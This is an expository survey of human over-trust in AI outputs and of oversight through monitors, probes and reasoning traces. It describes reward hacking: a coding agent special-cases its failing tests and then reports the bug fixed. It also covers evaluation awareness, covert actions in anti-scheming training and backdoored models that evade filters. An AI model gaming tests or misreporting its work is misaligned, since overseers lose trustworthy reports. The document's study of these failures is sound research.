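# Human over-trust in AI outputs, and oversight of a model's internal reasoning

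## Over-trust, and the places where an AI system can be checked

Over-trust means relying on an AI system's output more than the system's reliability warrants. A doctor who acts on a wrong automated diagnosis is over-trusting it, and so is a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. Oversight means finding out what an AI system is doing and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

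Over-trust matters for oversight because much oversight ends with a person reading what an AI system wrote and deciding whether to accept it. If the text is wrong but convincing, this check fails. One proposal is therefore to also check how the model produced the output, by examining the reasoning it writes before answering and the numbers it computes along the way.

### Misuse and disuse of automation

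Researchers studied over-trust long before language models, mostly in aviation, shipping and process control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, opens with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also trust automation too little, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

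Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. They attribute disuse largely to false alarms.

Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on is too much trouble. They use "overtrust" for the attitude, meaning trust that exceeds what the system can do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, study the behaviour and call it overreliance. Experimenters mostly measure behaviour, since they can count how often someone accepts a wrong answer. The broad sense of "over-trust" includes this behaviour.

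Lee and See also discuss the resolution of trust, meaning how precisely it tracks ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what a system can do changes people's trust in it only slightly. This is an obvious hazard with language models, whose abilities the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as "jagged", meaning that a system may manage a hard task and then fail at one that looks simpler. People still need some trust, which Lee and See say takes the place of supervision when nobody can observe the work directly.

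Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation without checking it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two errors. People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the automation did not point it out, and an error of commission when they follow automated advice that is wrong.

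In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated cases each. Every case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software gave no alerts in a third of the cases, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in another third, and flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one in the rest.

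| Software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous medicine | Cases in which students withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the software. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a significant difference. The rates for students in a simulation may not carry over to a hospital ward, but qualified clinicians make the same kind of mistake. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted an incorrect automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs.

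The first two rows of the table are a reason for people not to simply trust less. Correct alerts prevented most of the omissions, and a student who ignored every alert would have lost that benefit. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

Researchers have not settled why people miss an AI system's errors. Some people never look at the information that would expose the error. Lyell and colleagues note from earlier experiments that others look at all of it and still follow the bad advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. As a system improves, its users may therefore get worse at catching the errors that remain.

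Language models pose a difficulty that a one-line drug alert does not. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model produces invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, so the wording gives the reader little warning. Knowing that models make things up is not much protection either. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that this knowledge is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

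### From prompt to answer

Following a prompt through a language model shows where else a check could go. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then recalculates those lists, mixing in relevant information from other tokens. The lists computed at each layer are the model's activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training sets them, and they ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again.

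Bengio and colleagues describe a network's layers as progressing from simple features to abstract ones. In a network that processes images, early layers may respond to edges and later layers to faces. The network learns these features during training instead of having engineers write them in, so the finished model's activations have no labels explaining what they represent.

Before answering, many current models write step-by-step text called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and gives a neat line-by-line explanation. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chooses coffee beans. The sugar cube answer is a small example of the over-trust problem, because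 a tidy explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

A model's final output may be an answer for a person to read or an action. An agent is a model connected to tools, so its text can run a program, edit a file or fetch a web page. Developers usually add other software around the model. One common component is an output filter, a separate program that reads the finished answer and blocks it if it looks harmful.

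### Behavioural and mechanistic oversight

Behavioural oversight means judging a model only by its outputs and actions. Examples include model tests, output filters and human review. Mechanistic oversight means judging a model by its activations or weights. Its tools include probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property from the activations, and activation verbalizers, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language.

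Reasoning traces are hard to classify as either outputs or internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement of research plans at the AI company Anthropic, groups written reasoning with outputs under "black-box" methods and reserves "white-box" for methods that inspect activations. This grouping is correct in terms of access, because a trace is text that the model produces. But people treat a trace, unlike an answer, as evidence about how the model reached its answer.

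There is some reason to check a model's written reasoning, or trace. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a calculation too long for one pass through the layers can run through the written steps, where an observer can follow it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for searching traces for signs of an intention to misbehave, but acknowledges that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. A lot of computation takes place inside the layers between one token and the next, and the model doesn't have to write it down. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer.

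A monitor is a program that checks an AI system's outputs, actions, traces or activations for signs of trouble. It is often another AI model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one advanced model to watch another by reading its actions and reasoning text. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence the monitor has. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, whether an agent can be caught doing something undesirable.

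The evidence a monitor sees affects how well it works. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors reading the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that monitorability can also be based on activations.

### One example: the agent that special-cases its tests

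Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that converts durations such as "1h30m" into minutes. Three of the project's automated tests are failing. The agent leaves the faulty conversion alone and adds three lines. Each line checks whether the input matches the exact text used in one of the failing tests and, if so, returns the number needed to pass that test. The tests now pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, but the function still uses the faulty conversion for every other duration.

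Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to check. The duration function is an invented example of a real behaviour. In an experiment in *MONA* (2025), a model learned by trial and error to write both test cases and solutions. After about 500 training steps, an agent trained in the ordinary way was typically writing one trivial test, repeating it ten times and supplying an incorrect solution that passed. Later it settled on solutions that returned a constant. *hacktrace* (2026) concludes that a passing test result is not sufficient evidence that an agent has done the task.

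An output filter would let the three lines through because they contain no malware or dangerous instructions, and the filter isn't designed to check whether a function converts durations correctly.

A human reviewer has the agent's summary, a report showing that every test passed, and the changed code. Anyone who reads the code closely can see the special cases. Most competent programmers would probably spot them in a ten-line change, but perhaps not in a two-thousand-line change at the end of the day. The clean test report could lead the reviewer into an error of omission, and the confident summary into an error of commission. The reviewer could still expose the fault in seconds by trying "2h", or any other duration missing from the tests. Behavioural oversight can therefore catch this agent if somebody doubts the result enough to run a new test.

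A trace monitor reads what the agent wrote while it worked. If the agent wrote that the general repair is difficult and that returning the expected values will do, the monitor has strong evidence of a shortcut. The remark also helps show whether the shortcut was deliberate, which the finished code does not. If the trace mentions only "handling the remaining cases", the monitor has little more to go on than the reviewer of the finished code.

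A probe reads the activations as the agent writes the three lines and scores them for the property it was trained to detect. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability lab Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking and probes that detect it. A high score would show the company where to look but not what is wrong with the function, and it might be a false alarm.

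A well-written summary from the agent can persuade the reviewer, but the quality of the writing does not affect the probe's score. This is the simplest form of the argument for looking inside the model. However, somebody must still decide what to do about the score. A reviewer who sees both the alert and a clear account of the repair may well believe the account and dismiss the alert, so over-trust can defeat the check even when the probe worked.

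### How to score a monitor

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most monitors produce a score, and their operators choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also causes more false alarms.

Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

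A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are. If an agent special-cased the tests in 100 of 10,000 coding tasks, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 90 of the bad cases and 495 of the harmless ones. More than five in six alarms would be false. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley identified this as a common cause of disuse. Designers balance false alarms against misses without considering how often the condition occurs, and the people on duty stop heeding the alarm.

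UK AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its own evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. They treat the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound.

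## Theory: what checking outputs alone can and cannot establish

A better monitor would catch more of the cheating attempts that UK AISI's count leaves out. Some theorists have asked whether there are failures that no check on a model's inputs and outputs could find, however well designed. Such failures exist in theory, but their relevance to real systems depends on the conditions under which the proofs hold.

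### Filters that are weaker than the model

The most formal result comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup common in industry. An input filter first checks the user's prompt and can reject it. If the prompt passes, the model answers, and an output filter inspects the answer together with the prompt. Developers can query the model while training the filters, but the filters have no access to the model's weights. The input filter must also let ordinary prompts through, because rejecting every prompt would be safe but would make the model useless.

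The input filter in this setting runs much faster than the model. If the model takes *t* steps, the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Lecture 18*, notes on a lecture by Gluch). If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would take fewer than about a million.

For any ordinary model, and any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, Ball and colleagues prove that there is an altered model and a supply of harmful prompts such that:

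- the harmful prompts make the altered model produce harmful output;
- on nearly all ordinary prompts, the altered model behaves exactly as the original does;
- no filter within the speed limit can tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones much better than by guessing.

The proof relies on a kind of problem that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

Their second theorem concerns output filters and, unlike the first, covers filters that run for longer than the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the version of the work for the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines harm by what an output eventually causes in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure of harm, and computing it may take far longer than running either of them. The paper shows that for every model, there is an altered model of similar speed and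 a measure of harm for which the altered model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original's ordinary outputs. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

This theorem does not rule out filters for harm that is easy to recognise, such as plainly written bomb instructions, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such filters are trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. However, they choose the measure of harm in the theorem along with the altered model. The theorem therefore establishes that some kind of harm escapes every efficient filter, but not that discrimination in business plans does.

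Ball and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". They want government auditors to have access to model weights and argue that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability.

### Why the gap in computing power matters

The input theorem assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that if the filter could match the model, a company could simply use the filter instead of the untrusted model. The company would also have to establish that the filter was safe, which is the same problem it had with the model. The assumption fits current practice. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading models have. A larger filter would make every answer slower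 and more expensive.

Ball and colleagues use the same reasoning against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals and could guard more powerful agents. A guard weaker than the agent can't reliably block harmful prompts, and if the guard is just as capable, they see little reason to run the agent. The second point is less convincing, because a system that only predicts consequences would not do the agent's work, so a company might well pay for both.

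The 2025 version includes stronger theorems that cover every efficient input filter, regardless of its speed relative to the model. These theorems require the altered model to be built to work with the malicious user, through a shared secret or a published key. In the main theorem, any user can trigger the harmful behaviour without such an arrangement, but someone must still have built the altered model.

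### What the filtering theorems leave open

The theorems show that models exist for which filtering fails, but not that any model in use is one of them. Marinov and Fitzgerald say so explicitly, noting that the malicious model in their proof is a new wrapper built around the original. The proof also does not establish how many attacks a filter stops on an honestly trained model, which has to be measured.

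Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body without access to the weights needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator who has no grounds to trust the developer. It has less force for a company filtering its own model, which knows how it trained the model and has no reason to add a hidden routine. Ball and colleagues also cite the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that experts had regarded as contrived. The theft is a reason to take artificial constructions seriously, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

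The theorems also do not show that a monitor inside the model would succeed. One informal reason for hope is that a probe, though far weaker than the model, can read the model's results instead of recomputing them. Once the model has solved a problem that the filter was too slow to solve, the solution is somewhere in the model's activations. But the probe's designers would need to know what to look for and how the model encodes it, and no theorem provides that knowledge. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that without further assumptions about the model's internals, even a filter as powerful as the model might be fooled.

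### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Both theorems rest on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and others introduced in 1996. Anyone can solve such a puzzle, but only by spending a set amount of time on it. The standard version takes a number *r*, squares it *t* times in succession, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, where *n* is the product of two large primes:

*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

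A person who knows the primes *p* and *q* can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Take *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5. The exponent is 32, its remainder after division by 24 is 8, and 2^8 leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 35. Squaring 2 five times and taking the remainder each time gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and again 11. The shortcut saves little here, but it saves almost all the work when *t* is in the billions. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that anyone without the primes must do the squarings one after another, even with many processors. The 2026 version also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

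In October 2026 AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about how hard some problems are, which is a reason to check whether the assumptions still hold. The best known of these beliefs was the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain type of logical formula. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman.

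The new algorithm doesn't help with factoring either. Its exponent still grows almost in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the exponent for the best published factoring methods grows roughly as the cube root of the number of digits. Translating a factoring problem into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm would therefore be much slower than the methods cryptographers already allow for.

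Two other conjectures were disproved in the same month. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, explains that one held that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*² steps, and the other that finding all the shortest paths in a network of *n* nodes takes about *n*³. Both problems were already easy by cryptographic standards, so judging by their scope, the October results do not undermine the filtering theorems.

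A later announcement is harder to assess because it does not identify the systems affected. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If factoring is affected, anyone could take the shortcut, and the standard puzzle used in the formal proof of 2025 would stop working. The 2026 version draws on time-lock puzzles in general, and cryptographers have built others from lattice problems. Lattices also underlie the main post-quantum encryption standards, which the two companies describe as unaffected, so the result would probably survive in some form. Even if a broken assumption invalidated the proof, filters would work no better than before.

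### What 3,000 clean tests establish

The altered model in the input theorem matches the original on nearly all ordinary prompts, so a tester who tried only ordinary prompts would almost never tell them apart. This is an extreme case of underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one explanation. Two models can have different policies (rules for turning inputs into outputs) and still give the same answer on every test. On a smaller scale, the function from the agent that special-cased its tests would pass the project's test suite, and so would a properly repaired function.

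Testing outputs can still put an upper bound on how often a model fails. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1%, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher *p*. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, when no test fails, the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

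A 0.1% bound on the failure rate is a weak assurance for a widely used system, because at ten million requests a day it would allow up to 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests were all short questions in English, the bound would not cover long tasks in Turkish.

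Marinov and Fitzgerald's lecture notes include a theorem about classifiers, from 2020 work by Goldwasser and others, that shows exactly where the guarantee stops. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class of rules. The richness of the class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. Given enough random examples for that dimension, any two rules in the class that agree on all the examples will also agree on nearly all new inputs from the same source, but they may disagree completely on inputs from anywhere else. The 2020 method therefore searches for two rules that fit every example but disagree about the new input. If it finds such a pair, it gives no answer.

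This is a principled way to handle underdetermination, but it seems hard to apply to a language model. A large network could follow so many different policies that at least two would disagree on almost any unfamiliar input, and the system would decline most of its work.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines the statistical bound, which assumes that the model treats a test like any other input. Even when the tests resemble real use in every respect the testers thought of, some other detail may reveal that they are tests. The model can then behave differently when that detail is present, in which case the results describe only its behavior under test.

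Tests can greatly understate a model's failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests, and misbehaves on 5% of the inputs it takes for real use but on none that it takes for tests. Of 3,000 tests, only 30 would then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The chance that it passes all 30 is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If it did, the testers would report a failure rate below 0.1% when its real rate was 5%. If the model recognised every test, it would always pass, and running more tests would only make the testers more confident in the wrong result.

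In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across their evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But in its reasoning traces, the model often mentioned that it was probably being evaluated, and this awareness made covert actions less common than they were without it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement, which a reader would have had no reason to suspect from the 0.4% rate alone.

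The bound fails whether a model is scheming or has only learned to be careful in situations that look like safety tests.

Checking a random sample of real use partly remedies the limits of behavioural oversight. The model then has no test to recognise, and the sample comes from the use that oversight is meant to cover. But this works only if the person or program checking the sample can tell a failure from a success.

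### Answers that look right to the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is about what happens when a judge cannot tell whether an AI's output is good. It describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system has a predictor that takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they are expected to like.

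Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, and another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. All of them lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so the raters approve of them equally. Training or selecting on human approval therefore rewards any plan that looks right, including plans that produce a misleading video.

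Yet to predict the picture correctly, the predictor must have computed what the thief would do to the camera. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened. They would hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard cases.

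Two different reporters would do well in this training. The **direct translator** translates what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the direct translator looks up the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. In the easy cases people draw the correct conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers and score equally well in training. In the hard cases the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person that it is.

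The problem is worse if the people labelling the training cases make mistakes. A direct translator is penalised for contradicting a mistaken label, whereas a human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores perfectly. Over-trust is therefore a problem in training as well as in use. If raters accept convincing errors as readily as the medical students accepted wrong alerts, training on their ratings favours a reporter that shares their errors.

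Christiano and colleagues consider installing more cameras and hiring more attentive raters sensible but not sufficient. This approach may fail against a system capable of sophisticated plans, and it leaves people adding sensors to keep up with an AI that is searching for ways around them. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator could ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without conveying any of the state's information about the diamond.

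These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for a training method with no conceivable counterexample, and they count a method as failing if one plausible story defeats it. They say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. The direct translator might be simpler, in which case training could well find it first. But the argument does establish that good results on cases people can judge do not show which reporter training has found. This applies to mechanistic oversight too, since the reporter has full access to the predictor's internals and can still learn to give the answers people would have believed anyway.

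### Where the labels for a deception detector come from

Whether the diamond is still there is at least a question of fact. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world to avoid having to decide what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. A deception detector has to address those questions, which leads to the most serious objection to reading a model's internals. Developers need labelled examples to build and test a detector, and the labels mostly come from behaviour.

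In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to evaluate such detectors. The three authors work at Google DeepMind and want these detectors to succeed. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A detector would be most valuable when a model's behaviour shows no sign of deception, but then an observer cannot label the behaviour as deceptive.

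Strategic deception is hard to distinguish from a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, which looks much more like the dog's behaviour than the poker player's. A detector that catches this behaviour may have learned to recognise a reflex, and strategic deception may look different inside a network.

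Role-play adds a further ambiguity. Chatbots are normally trained to be honest, so experimenters who want examples of deception often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. The model may then be following an instruction to play a dishonest character, with no intention of misleading anyone. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. If a model contradicts something it stated in another conversation, it may be reporting a belief that the new prompt gave it, which an experimenter could mistake for a lie.

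Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem and find all of them useful and none sufficient by itself:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, and leave intent aside | Someone must still establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the reasoning trace | Sound for current models, but may not remain a complete solution |
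| Train models to be deceptive on purpose | Their motives and beliefs are as hard to establish as any other model's |
| Collect cases of deception from real use | The same questions of belief and motive arise |
| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | Checking this requires labelled complex cases |

The last row describes the same problem as the reporter's, because the detector is needed for hard cases but people can supply answers only for easy ones.

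None of this gives behavioural oversight an advantage. Smith and colleagues point out that the lack of labels equally affects methods that never look inside the model, such as asking it follow-up questions to see whether it lied. Researchers can also improve the labels through experiments, by changing what the model has been told about the other party's beliefs and seeing whether it changes its story, as the poker player would and the dog might not. This is slow and still relies on inference from behaviour, but it draws on many controlled comparisons, whereas an ordinary reviewer has a single transcript.

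The difficulty also depends on what the detector is supposed to detect. A developer can see in the code whether a coding agent special-cased its tests, and can therefore label thousands of examples and measure a probe's errors directly. The developer cannot tell from the code whether the agent meant to mislead the reviewer when it reported the bug as fixed, and validating a probe on special-casing does not show that it can detect that intent.

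## Experiments on people: how often wrong AI answers are accepted

The raters in the diamond vault approve any plan that looks right to them. Several experiments have measured how often people similarly accept answers from real language models. The researchers control whether the model's answer is right and count how many people accept it.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have obvious but wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, about each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short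 explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave pooled three experiments with 1,372 participants. When people consulted a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted the answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

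The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's harm than the three-in-four figure, because many people would have thought of the same wrong answer on their own. People without a chatbot failed more than half of the puzzles. If the chatbot affected results only when people consulted it, its wrong answers turned success into failure in about 27% of those consultations (the 14.3-point fall divided by the 52.8% of puzzles on which people asked).

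*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, makes this distinction in how it measures automation bias. Participants made one estimate alone and another while seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers counted automation bias only when the first estimate was correct and both the AI's prediction and the final estimate were wrong. This excludes mistakes that participants would have made anyway, which an acceptance rate such as 73% includes.

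### Not saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can decline to approve something, which is often the safest choice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

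The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants also won 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost anything for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
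| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown without asking | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 2, without money at stake, AI advice raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. Experiment 4 most closely resembles search engines that put an AI summary above the results, and there too people almost stopped declining to answer.

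Participants may have been delegating sensibly when they followed the advice, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot have been because it was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. Someone who has found chatbots useful for trivia has a fair reason to trust one about a film, and when the researchers tried stronger models, including GPT-5.5, these often got every question right except the hardest. The experiments do show that people did not notice when they had reached questions the tool could not answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

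The rise in confidence is itself a problem for review, because a confident reviewer has no reason to ask a colleague or look something up. Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise in confidence, from 65% to 77%, even though about half of their chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

### Learning from feedback

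*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people's trust in an AI system that keeps making mistakes depends on whether somebody tells them about the mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

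Their third experiment had 420 students, about half of whom held conversations with the model. The model argued for the correct answer on each of the first four questions with some of these students, and for the wrong answer each time with others. The fifth question was always one the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

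| | Model right on the first four questions | Model wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to discount a bad advisor. But the good advisor's record made students far more likely to accept its one error, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

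An earlier experiment ended with a question that the student was unsure about, and the model was even more persuasive there. Without feedback, it persuaded 90% of students after four correct answers and 89% after four wrong ones. In a version with feedback, it still persuaded 61% after four wrong answers, although students given this advisor rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. These students distrusted the advisor but mostly relied on it anyway, which illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

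Trust in the model was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as participants saw that the model was reliable. On the first question of their fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, 83% of the people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. When the advisor was human (another participant with the same instructions), 50% switched.

Feedback also left students unsure why an advisor was wrong. They rated the always-wrong model about as likely to be making honest errors as to be following instructions to mislead them, although it had in fact been given such instructions. A human overseer could therefore notice that an AI system keeps giving wrong answers but treat it as unreliable when it is deliberately misleading them.

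These models were set up to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not supposed to do. In the third experiment, a conversation persuaded 42% of students, while a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17%.

### Pay, effort and time

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they solved, and found out after each one whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. This is a step towards appropriate reliance, not just greater suspicion, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

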